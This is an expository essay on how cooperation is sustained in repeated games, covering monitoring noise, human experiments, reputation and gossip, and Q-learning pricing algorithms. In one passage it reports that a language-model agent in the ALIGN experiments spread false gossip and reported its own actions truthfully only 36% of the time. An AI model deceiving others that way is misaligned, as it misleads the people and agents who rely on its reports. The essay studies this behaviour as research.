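Private monitoring is harder than public monitoring because players don't always know when a punishment has started. Suppose Row and Column play grim trigger and always carry out the action they intend, but each misreads the other's action in 1% of rounds and learns its payoffs only at the end. After the first round, Row sees a defection. In equilibrium Column always cooperates in the first round, so Row knows it has misread the action. Column has almost certainly read Row correctly and is about to cooperate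 again. If Row punishes, it gets 5 in the next round and both players then defect permanently, which gives Row a total of about 104. If Row ignores the signal, it can expect about 168.

So Row ignores the signal, and Column would do the same. But then a deliberate defection in the first round would also go unpunished. A public signal avoids this problem because each player knows that the other has seen the same signal and expects punishment. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that when the errors in the two players' signals are independent, equilibria without randomisation typically cannot support cooperation.

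Theorists have found two ways to use randomisation. In one, each player starts by choosing at random between grim trigger and always defecting. A bad signal is then evidence that the partner chose to defect, so punishing makes sense. In the other, each player randomises so that the partner is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Economists call these equilibria belief-free because a player does not need to guess what the partner has seen.

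The principle is the same with and without misreadings, although the probabilities differ. In an example without misreadings at δ = 0.99, a player always cooperates if the partner cooperated in the last round. If the partner defected, the player cooperates with probability 32.7% if it cooperated itself in that round and 66.3% if it defected. The partner can expect a total of 300 points if the player is about to cooperate and 297 if the player is about to defect, whatever the partner does. Defecting on a cooperator gains the partner 2 points now but has a 67.3% chance of lowering its expected total from the next round on by 3 points, an expected loss of exactly 2 points after discounting.

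The weakness of this equilibrium is that each player must randomise with exact probabilities to maintain the other's incentives, but an indifferent player has no reason to prefer those probabilities. People or programs seem unlikely to arrive at it except by design.

### Shorter rounds carry less information

Shortening the rounds pushes δ towards 1, but that doesn't always make cooperation easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that all seem to make players more patient: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions are fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. The three are equivalent under perfect monitoring but not under imperfect monitoring, because a shorter round also contains less evidence about what the players did.

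Suppose two partners run a service and see only the thank-you notes from customers. The notes arrive at random, averaging three a day if both partners work and one a day if one shirks. The payoffs are those of the running example, now earned per day, and δ is 0.99 per day. A round with no notes is the strongest sign of shirking, so the partners punish each other after such a round.

| Length of round | δ per round | Chance of no note if both work | Chance of no note if one shirks | Best payoff per day |
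|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.99 | 5% | 37% | 2.69 |
| 12 hours | 0.995 | 22% | 61% | 1.84 |
| 6 hours | 0.9975 | 47% | 78% | 1 (no cooperation) |

The last column comes from the formula for the loss from punishment. A whole day without a note is seven times as likely if someone shirks, so it is good evidence of shirking. Six hours without one is only 1.6 times as likely, so the punishments needed to deter shirking would reduce payoffs by 3.1 points a day, more than the 2 points that cooperation is worth. Cooperation therefore disappears when the period is shortened from a day to six hours, which raises δ from 0.99 to 0.9975.

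Delaying the information can restore cooperation. If the partners still choose every six hours but see the notes only at the end of each day, they can judge the day as a whole. The hardest deviation to deter is shirking for a single six-hour shift, which raises the chance of a day without notes from 5% to 8%. Deterring it lowers each partner's payoff by 0.77 a day, so each can get about 2.23.

The loss also depends on the kind of signal the partners see. If they instead see complaints, which arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day when both work and 0.5 a day when one shirks, a complaint is still about five times as likely under shirking even in a very short round. The loss therefore levels off at 2/(5 − 1) = 0.5 a day as rounds get shorter. Two programs that trade every second may have an extremely high δ per round, but whether that helps them cooperate depends on what they can learn in a second.

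### How people handle noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session.

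At the lowest benefit, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium, people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the three higher benefits, where cooperative equilibria exist, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. Sessions with the highest benefit also varied the error rate:

| Chance that a choice is reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
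|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more willing to overlook a first defection when it could have been an accident, and many seemed to wait for two or three defections in a row before punishing. However, someone who retaliates only after two defections in a row loses to a partner who defects every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, although it is an equilibrium at the highest benefit. They had suspected that people would find it odd to cooperate just after both players have defected. In the sessions with the highest benefit and the highest error rate, an estimated 23% of players still always defected, though this earned less there than the cooperative strategies. FORRT's replication record lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016,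 which succeeded.

This leniency doesn't seem to come from kindness. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) compares the same people's choices with how much money they later gave to a stranger. People who gave more were no more lenient than others, and they cooperated more only where cooperation was not an equilibrium. People who tended to attribute unprovoked defections to error cooperated more.

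Dal Bó and Fréchette review several experiments with other kinds of signal. In one, by Aoyagi and colleagues, signals were wrong 10% of the time and δ was 0.9. In the last four matches, people cooperated in 65% of first rounds with perfect monitoring, 73% with public signals and 61% with private ones. Private signals reduced cooperation less than the theory might suggest. People with private signals overlooked first defections as readily as those with public signals, but were less likely to stop punishing once they had started.

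Matsushima and Toyama ran a private-monitoring experiment at δ = 0.967, or about 30 expected rounds, which is the closest of these studies to 0.99. People cooperated in 78% of first rounds when signals were 90% accurate and in 44% when they were 60% accurate. The lower rate is about what Dal Bó and Fréchette would predict for a game played only once. In the belief-free equilibrium that the experimenters used as a benchmark, players react more strongly to less accurate signals, because a weak signal needs a large response to deter anyone. People instead reacted less strongly to them, with a bad signal lowering cooperation by about 51 percentage points at 90% accuracy and about 17 at 60%. Reacting less to unreliable evidence is sensible, but it gives the partner little reason to cooperate.

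## Cooperation when partners change

Grim trigger, tit for tat and their variants depend on a defector having to face the same partner again. In a large population, a player can often leave and find someone new. Suppose strangers always open with cooperation and punish only players who have defected on them. In the running example, a player could then defect on a new partner every round and earn 5 each time. At δ = 0.99, the discounted total is 500 points, compared with 300 for cooperating. Raising the discount factor doesn't help, because serial defection earns two thirds more than cooperation at every value of δ.

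### Making a new partner expensive

*Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies players who can end a partnership at any time and start again with someone who can't see their past. Berker and Conitzer suggest that AI agents such as trading bots might hide their identity more easily than people can. In their solution, every partnership follows the same planned sequence of actions, which begins with a low-payoff phase that they call hazing. If one player deviates, the other leaves, and both have to start again from the first step with new partners. A harsher punishment would achieve nothing, because the punished player would leave.

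Their example is a game with three actions (Row's payoff first):

| | D | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| **C₁** | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **C₂** | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

D strictly dominates the other actions, so the only equilibrium of the stage game gives each player 4, while the social optimum gives each 8. The plan is to play D in the first round, C₁ in the second and C₂ from then on. This gives payoffs of 4, 5, 8, 8 and so on.

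A player who defects in a C₂ round gets 14 instead of 8, gaining 6, but must then repeat the opening, earning 4 and 5 instead of 8 and 8. At δ = 0.99 this loses 4 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.9801 = 6.90, for a net loss of 0.90. Defecting in the C₁ round also gains 6 and leads to the same later loss. In the first round, D is the best reply. The plan is therefore stable, and it yields 793 of a possible 800 points.

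Shorter openings don't deter defection. If partners started with C₁, a player could defect and leave every round, earning 11 each time. If they went straight from D to C₂, a player could earn 4 and 14 in alternate rounds, an average of 9. Longer openings also deter defection but delay the best outcome for no benefit. The plan requires a δ of at least 0.897, whereas grim trigger between fixed partners would sustain C₂ at any δ of at least 0.6.

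The prisoner's dilemma has no intermediate action, so the opening has to be mutual defection. In the running example at δ = 0.99, it has to last two rounds, the same as a punishment between fixed partners. Strangers have to play those two rounds at the start of every partnership, while fixed partners only threaten to play them. If partnerships last forever, each player loses only about 4 points out of 300. But if outside events end 10% of partnerships after each round, players spend 19% of their rounds in the opening phase and average 2.62 points instead of 3.

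When δ is close to 1, an opening deters defection if players give up more payoff during it than they could gain by defecting. In the three-action game, they give up 7 and could gain 6. Finding the opening that gives up the least payoff is like paying at least a given sum with coins of fixed values while overpaying as little as possible. Berker and Conitzer prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but their algorithms run quickly on randomly generated games.

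Hazing also penalises newcomers who have never defected. A player who could prove its good record to a new partner might not need it.

### The donation game

Under indirect reciprocity, players help those who have helped others. The standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which no pair meets twice and each player alternates between donor and recipient.

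Suppose that everyone sees every action, and that all donations stop for good after any defection. A donor who cooperates now can expect −c, then b, then −c again, and so on. The discounted total is

−c + δb − δ²c + … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who defects gets 0 now and 0 afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

δ ≥ c/b.

The threshold is the same for two fixed players who can donate to each other simultaneously. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so the grim-trigger condition (T − R)/(T − P) also equals c/b. Public information can therefore replace a lasting partner. With c = 1 and b = 5, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the threshold is only 0.2. At δ = 0.99, cooperating is worth 198.5 points to a donor.

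Zhu and colleagues state four propositions about this game. If the number of rounds is finite and known, defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even when all actions are public. If the game is endless but only the donor and recipient see each action, defection is again the only such equilibrium. If the game is endless and actions are public, cooperation is possible when δ ≥ c/b. The same condition is enough if only the recipient sees the action but can broadcast a message about it, which they call public gossip.

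The strategies in the proof of the last proposition need repair. Donors refuse to help anyone whom a recipient has reported as a defector, and recipients report truthfully. But refusing also counts as defection, so the recipient reports that donor too. At δ = 0.99, refusing leaves the donor with nothing from then on, whereas helping the defector and keeping a good reputation is worth 198.5. The donor would rather help, so the threat to refuse defectors isn't credible. The usual remedy is to let donors refuse someone with a bad reputation without harming their own. Recipients are then indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because their reports don't affect their own payoffs.

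### Gossip among language-model agents

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium in the game with gossip, so Zhu and colleagues tested what language-model agents would do. In their system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message about the donor in a public log. Each donor sees the log and its own past interactions before acting. The prompt describes the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and gives the discount factor as a number. In the main runs, it also explains how to check whether a strategy is subgame perfect.

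Nine agents played 36 rounds, one pair per round, so every pair met exactly once and each agent played eight rounds, four as donor. The table shows how often donors cooperated, averaged over five runs. The first four models are chat models, and Zhu and colleagues class the other four as reasoning models.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, agents told of 36 rounds | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 |
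|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |

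Except in the second column, the agents were told that rounds would continue indefinitely, but the experimenters stopped the game after 36. The reported payoffs confirm that the games were short. Under full cooperation an agent averages 2 points a round, and eight such rounds are worth about 15.45 at δ = 0.99, close to the reported 15.44. Those eight rounds carry less than 8% of the weight of an endless game. The instructions were also inconsistent, because nine agents who never meet the same partner twice run out of pairs after 36 rounds.

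Since the game always lasted 36 rounds, the last four columns compare agents that differed only in their prompts. DeepSeek's reasoning model never cooperated when it was told the length and always cooperated when it was told that the game was endless and δ was 0.99. The discount factor was also only a number in the prompt, so the runs test whether a model takes a stated δ into account. Some models clearly did. At δ = 0.1, for example, the reasoning from DeepSeek's model stated that the expected loss from a bad reputation was smaller than the 1 point it saved by defecting.

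Gossip raised average cooperation across the eight models from 6% to 86% at δ = 0.99. The average was 32% at δ = 0.1 and 66% at δ = 0.5. The theoretical threshold is δ = 0.2, and DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini responded much as the theory allows. But the experiment had no runs at values such as 0.15 or 0.25, so it can't show that behaviour changes at the threshold itself. It also provides little evidence about the effect of raising δ from 0.5 to 0.99. LLaMA's cooperation rose from 1% to 94%, but Gemini's hardly changed, and the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen at 0.99 have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

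GPT-4o Mini almost always cooperated once there was gossip, even when cooperation was not an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no less cooperative in general, but respond more to incentives. Kimi is an exception, as it cooperated 52% of the time at δ = 0.1.

Words worked better than bare signals. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. It recovered to 99% once the agents knew that 1 meant approval. Qwen still cooperated only 36% of the time under that rule, compared with 69% when it could use words. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned from human text how to interpret praise and criticism. A written message can also explain why a donor refused to help. The repaired strategy above requires that information, which a label for the action alone can't provide.

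DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini, the two most consistent models, cooperated fully without the explanation of equilibrium and almost fully without a memory of their own earlier reflections. Without that memory, Kimi and Qwen always defected. LLaMA's cooperation fell from 94% to 17% in a related game where both partners chose at the same time, although gossip and a δ of 0.99 could support cooperation there too.

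Some of the gossip was false. In one case, Qwen publicly condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had cooperated. When Zhu and colleagues also let donors report on their own actions, Qwen never cooperated, and its reports were truthful in only 36% of rounds. In the first round of one game, it argued that nobody would punish a defection because there was no history yet. Even so, agents in the main game became less willing to help a newcomer that always defected. With most models, these agents also earned more than a pair of attackers who defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else.

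### Retaliation that spreads among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience, which seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' proposition that private information leaves only defection. In the model, as set out in *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023), an even number of players form random pairs every round to play a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can recognise past partners. Each player cooperates until a defection occurs in one of its own matches, and then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the community until it comes back to the player who started it.

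Suppose four players repeat the running example at δ = 0.99, and one of them defects. The defector and the victim both defect from then on. In the next round, they meet each other with probability 1/3. Otherwise, each meets one of the remaining two players, and everyone defects from the following round on. The defector's total is about 108, slightly more than the 104 it would get against a fixed partner who plays grim trigger, and far below the 300 it would get from cooperating.

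In larger communities a defector can exploit more people before retaliation arrives, but the gain grows slowly because the number of players who defect roughly doubles each round. A player who started to defect would earn a total of about 137 in a community of a thousand and about 171 in a community of a million. At δ = 0.99, the threat of retaliation would deter defection even in the larger community.

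Zhu and colleagues' proof excludes this kind of retaliation by assuming that other agents' strategies depend only on public information, whereas Kandori's players react to what they have seen privately. The proof also uses the rule that no pair meets twice, but that rule alone doesn't protect a defector from retaliation. If A defects on B, B can defect on C, and C on A, without any pair meeting twice.

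The rule has an indirect effect because an endless game without repeat meetings needs an unlimited supply of partners, and in a population that large, retaliation would almost never reach the original defector. The proposition is plausible for that case, but it does not apply to a fixed community whose members keep meeting at random.

### Getting victims to retaliate

Kandori's threat must also be credible, but a victim might prefer not to spread the collapse. In the four-player example, suppose the victim's next partner still cooperates. Defecting gains the victim 2 points immediately. Cooperating keeps that partner cooperative for one more round, in which the victim has a 1/3 chance of meeting it again and exploiting it for 4 extra points. That chance is worth only 1.32 points after discounting, so the victim defects.

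With T = 3.2 and S = 0.5, and the other payoffs unchanged, the victim would cooperate rather than defect. Defecting on a cooperative partner now gains only 0.2, while keeping that partner cooperative is worth 0.73. A third of the time, the victim meets the original defector instead and loses 0.5 by cooperating. On average, the victim gains 0.18 by cooperating. Kandori avoids this problem by requiring a large enough loss from cooperating with a defector. Pei objects that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

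Pei then presents a solution that Glenn Ellison published in 1994. After each round, a public random number determines whether the retaliation continues or everyone returns to cooperation. A victim therefore gains less from slowing the collapse, because cooperation may soon resume anyway. In the modified four-player game, retaliation is credible and still deters defection if the probability that it continues after each round is between about 22% and 62%.

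Ellison also found a way to do without the public number. The players can split their game into many separate ones, for instance with rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on as the first game and rounds 2, 102, 202 and so on as the second. Nobody then reacts to a defection in round 1 until round 101. Between rounds of the same game, the effective discount factor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is low enough for victims to retaliate and high enough to deter the first defection. With a δ of 0.99, victims in this example would not retaliate, because they would care too much about delaying the collapse.

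Accidents are a serious problem for retaliation without an amnesty. If each player in a community of a thousand has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake, about ten do so in the first round. With amnesties, players can still cooperate most of the time if mistakes are independent and rare enough.

Players who always defect are harder to deal with, because an amnesty doesn't change their behaviour. A player who has met several of them may see no point in cooperating again. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, find that even a small share of such players can destabilise earlier mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. They show that cooperation can survive in various environments if each player sees a few of the partner's past actions against others.

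Spreading retaliation also works less well in markets. Suppose a seller chooses between high and low effort, and a buyer decides whether to trust the seller. A buyer who has been cheated once still expects most other sellers to make high effort, so refusing to trust the next one would only mean missing a good deal. Pei describes a more elaborate construction by Deb and González-Díaz that delays punishment until buyers expect many sellers to have switched to low effort. If the community is large enough and the players are patient enough, this construction can support nearly any payoffs that leave both sides better off than in the stage game's equilibrium.

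Public reviews are a simpler remedy. In Zhu and colleagues' version of this market, sellers running on DeepSeek's reasoning model offered high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. Purchases of the more expensive customised product rose from 8% to 95%.

### When a few language models advise everyone

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which partners change but each client's adviser stays the same. A few language models each advise a fixed share of a very large population, whose members meet at random and follow the advice. The players are the language models (or the companies behind them), not the people and programs they advise. Each language model tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

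Shared advice can produce cooperation even in a single round. In the running example, suppose one model advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. The larger model's clients mostly meet each other, so it does best by recommending cooperation to all of them. The smaller model does best by recommending defection. The larger model's clients average 2.7 points and the smaller model's average 4.6. Shaki and colleagues prove that in a prisoner's dilemma, a model with a large enough share always does worse per client than its smaller rival, though in some other games the larger model does better.

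The paper proves an approximate version of the folk theorem for the repeated game, which again requires δ to be close enough to 1. After each round, the models see how often clients in each role chose each action, but not which model advised which client, so they can tell that someone departed from the plan but not whom to punish.

Shaki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a heist by a planner, a burglar and a driver, who each accuse one of the others. If each is accused once, all go free. If two accuse the third, that person pays a fine and the accusers get a reward. Three language models each advise 80% of the people in one role and 10% of those in each of the other roles. The models agree on a plan in which everyone is accused exactly once. If 1% more burglars than planned then accuse the planner, any of the three models could have given the advice, because all of them advise some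 burglars.

To find the culprit, the models take turns being under review. The model under review follows the plan, except that at secret random times it makes a test move by telling all its clients in each role to take the same action. The other models know how many clients it has, so they know how far it could shift the totals alone. If the totals shift further than that, another model must have deviated at the same time, and the review moves on to the next model. If the shifts stay within that limit but happen more often than the tests should, the others punish the model under review.

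This check can't stop every small deviation. The reviewed model could deviate slightly more often than its tests require and still stay within the permitted range. Another model could profit from a few deviations before one coincided with a test. Shaki and colleagues therefore prove only that the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. They can make ε as small as they like by making tests rarer, narrowing the permitted range and lengthening the review periods.

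Longer reviews require more patience. The proof limits the risk of punishing an innocent model using a term of the form exp(−2p²n), where p is the chance of a test in each round and n is the number of rounds in a review period. With p = 1%, this term falls below 5% only after about 15,000 rounds. The bound is conservative, and shorter reviews might be enough in practice. But at δ = 0.99, rounds after the first 500 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the theorem doesn't show that players this patient could sustain cooperation in this way.

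## Agents that learn by trial and error

The strategies so far are for players who already know the game and can predict how others will respond. Reinforcement learners start without that knowledge, so they may never find a cooperative equilibrium, even if one exists at δ = 0.99.

### Q-learning with one round of memory

Economists who study learning algorithms in repeated games mostly use Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table whose entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. A learner that remembers only the previous round of the prisoner's dilemma distinguishes four situations, one for each outcome of that round. It has two actions in each, so its table has eight entries.

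Suppose the learner takes action a in situation s, earns u and ends up in situation s′. It then updates a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [u + δ × highest Q in s′].

The learning rate α, often 0.15, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight on the learner's own estimate of future payoffs. Most of the time the learner takes the action with the higher entry in its table, but sometimes it explores by picking an action at random. The probability of exploring usually shrinks towards zero during training. Once learning stops, the table defines a fixed strategy, such as tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift, or a grim trigger that looks back one round.

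### A difference of 0.3%

Suppose the partner plays tit for tat and is about to cooperate. At δ = 0.99, cooperating forever is worth 300. A learner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 now, 0 in the next round and 3 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + 0.9801 × 300 = 299.03. Cooperating is better by 0.97 points, or 0.3% of the total.

| δ | Cooperate forever | Defect once, then cooperate | Loss from defecting once | Loss from always defecting |
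|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.0% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 14.6 | 2.7% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 29.3 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 59.15 | 1.4% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 299.03 | 0.3% | 65% |

A higher discount factor (δ) strengthens the incentive against lasting defection, but above about 0.83 it makes the choice in any single round harder to get right. A Q-learner compares its estimated values of cooperating and defecting now, in the same situation, rather than a lifetime of each. At a δ of 0.99, nearly all of each estimate comes from the same distant future, so the two differ by only a small fraction of their size.

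With a learning rate α of 0.15, a surprise payoff of 0 instead of 3 lowers a Q-learner's estimate by 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 points at any δ, so it does no more harm at 0.99 than at 0.9. Errors about future payoffs are more serious at 0.99 because they take longer to correct. A Q-learner that starts with estimates of zero and keeps cooperating with tit for tat removes only α(1 − δ) = 0.15% of the remaining error per round. It takes about 3,800 rounds to get within 0.97 points of the true value of 300. At δ = 0.9, it takes about 250 rounds to get within 0.7 points of 30. Until then, its choice depends on whether its estimate for cooperating or its estimate for defecting is further off.

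Other learning methods average the totals from whole matches, and they have a similar problem. If every round's payoff includes independent noise, telling the two plans apart takes about five times as many matches at a discount factor of 0.99 as at 0.9.

Errors can also favour cooperation. Against a partner who plays win-stay, lose-shift, always defecting earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for a discounted total of 301.0 at δ = 0.99. This is the best response, but a learner that misjudged the values by 0.4% might keep cooperating.

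### Two learners at once

Tit for tat never changes, so a learner facing it can treat it as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this no longer holds when the partner is learning too, because each learner's estimates may then be based on how its partner used to behave.

Cooperation also has to start on both sides. Suppose both learners' tables favour defection in every situation. A learner that tries cooperating usually gets 0 instead of 1 and learns not to repeat it. If each learner explores in 10% of rounds and picks either action with equal probability, both cooperate by chance in only one round in 400. Neither can learn that cooperating leads to more cooperation, because its partner's current strategy favours defection whatever it does.

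Chance can help learners escape mutual defection. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023) reports that random fluctuations in the learning process double the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%. This requires a high weight on future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate, and cooperation can take a long time to develop. *Self-Play q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand et al., 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners in self-play learn win-stay, lose-shift instead of permanent defection. In self-play, a learner trains against a copy of itself, which makes it easier for both sides to switch to cooperation together.

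### Q-learners and people in twelve games

In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues trained Q-learners on twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people. The payoffs T, P and S were 50, 25 and 12. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and δ ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs until neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or for a billion rounds at most. The pairs then played 1,000 rounds without learning. The data on people came from earlier experiments and 240 new participants.

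The table shows how often each group cooperated when the learners remembered one round.

| δ | R = 32, algorithms | R = 32, people | R = 40, algorithms | R = 40, people | R = 48, algorithms | R = 48, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 21% | 3% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 19% | 0.4% | 60% | 31% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 36% | 39% | 80% | 66% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 52% | 55% | 83% | 60% | 88% |

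The critical discount factors for grim trigger are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three rewards. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in every version except the one with δ = 0.5 and R = 32, yet the algorithms almost never cooperated in three of the others. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. People and algorithms still respond to much the same incentives. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found correlations above 0.8 between the cooperation rates of Q-learners and of people under similar conditions.

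The results depend heavily on exploration. In the runs above, random exploration alone would reach each table entry about 20 times. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this number to 1,000 at δ = 0.95, cooperation rose to 85% for R = 40 and 91% for R = 48, slightly above the rates for people, but fell from 38% to 8% for R = 32. When the agents remembered two rounds instead of one, cooperation at R = 48 rose close to 100% with the extra exploration but fell to 49% without it.

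More exploration leads more learners to win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection. This may explain why the results at R = 32 differ from those at R = 40 and 48. At R = 40, a defector gains 10 points and then loses 15 in the punishment round, so the punishment deters defection if δ is at least 2/3. At R = 32, the defector gains 18 and loses only 7, so the strategy can't be an equilibrium at any δ, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one. With the extra exploration, 92% of learners at R = 32 and δ = 0.95 ended up always defecting. The punishment is also slightly too weak in the running example, so the high cooperation at R = 40 and 48 might not carry over to it.

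More patience did not always increase cooperation. At R = 48, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered cooperation from 66% to 60%, because more learners adopted a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. This strategy cooperates only after both players have defected, so two learners who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Learners can fall into this pattern by accident. After a long run of mutual defection, a learner's estimate for defecting may fall below its barely tested estimate for cooperating. If this happens to both at about the same time, both switch and earn 48, which raises their estimates for cooperating. Either could then earn 50 by defecting, but their tables undervalue what would follow. The study has no data above 0.95, and this reversal makes it risky to extrapolate to 0.99.

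When people cooperated, they mostly used tit for tat and grim trigger, while algorithms with a fixed partner hardly ever learned grim trigger. When Kasberger and colleagues had the algorithms switch partners within groups of ten, grim trigger became their main cooperative strategy. Cooperation still stayed below 10% unless the discount factor δ was 0.95 and the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, was at least 40.

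### Do pricing algorithms punish each other?

Much of economists' interest in Q-learning comes from a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had two Q-learners set prices for competing products at δ = 0.95. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered both prices from the last period, so it had to distinguish 225 situations. In the stage equilibrium both would charge about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.93. Although they were not instructed to collude, the algorithms settled on prices well above the equilibrium, which harms buyers.

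Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and over the following periods both returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, similar to the trigger strategies in repeated-game theory.

Later work showed that high prices don't require punishment. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes Q-learners without memory that still cooperate in cycles in a prisoner's dilemma. They can't be retaliating, since they have no record of the last round. High prices may also arise because ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the price it has just charged. Asker and colleagues found that prices fall to the competitive level when short-sighted algorithms also calculate what the other prices would have earned. *Learning to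 Charge More* (2025) follows established usage in calling collusion genuine if punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to find profitable undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested which kind this was. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the strategies. Average prices were two thirds of the way from the equilibrium to the joint-profit price. Undercutting drew the same response as before, and both prices returned to normal in 98% of pairs. Undercutting for one period and then going back to the old strategy lost money in 92% of pairs.

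But this is only one of many possible deviations. For each algorithm, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to its partner's fixed strategy and found that switching to it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both algorithms were playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The original study had reported that about half of its pairs were in equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two findings are compatible, because the earlier test seems to have covered only single deviations in situations that arise in normal play. By the one-shot deviation principle, such a test can't rule out profitable longer deviations, since a player might gain by deviating again in the situations that follow.

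Their other tests are also evidence against deliberate punishment. Raising one price towards the joint-profit level caused the same price drop as cutting it. When the algorithms faced a grim-trigger opponent that started out cooperating, 77% undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation. Pairing algorithms from separate training runs removed 80% of the price increase. The table could have represented a working punishment strategy, since the researchers wrote two by hand in the same format.

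This is likely because exploration fades as training proceeds. The algorithms then visit only a narrow range of prices and leave the rest of the table almost untested. Prices remain high because neither algorithm tries the profitable deviations. More thorough training may narrow the gap. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best response was 10.4%.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats such algorithms as carrying out a punishment code, citing the behaviour Calvano and colleagues observed. The best-response calculation is stronger evidence because it checks every possible deviation against the partner's actual strategy. But it covers only table-based learners in one market at δ = 0.95, and algorithms built on neural networks could behave differently.

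It is also unclear how well these simulations represent real markets. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

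### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

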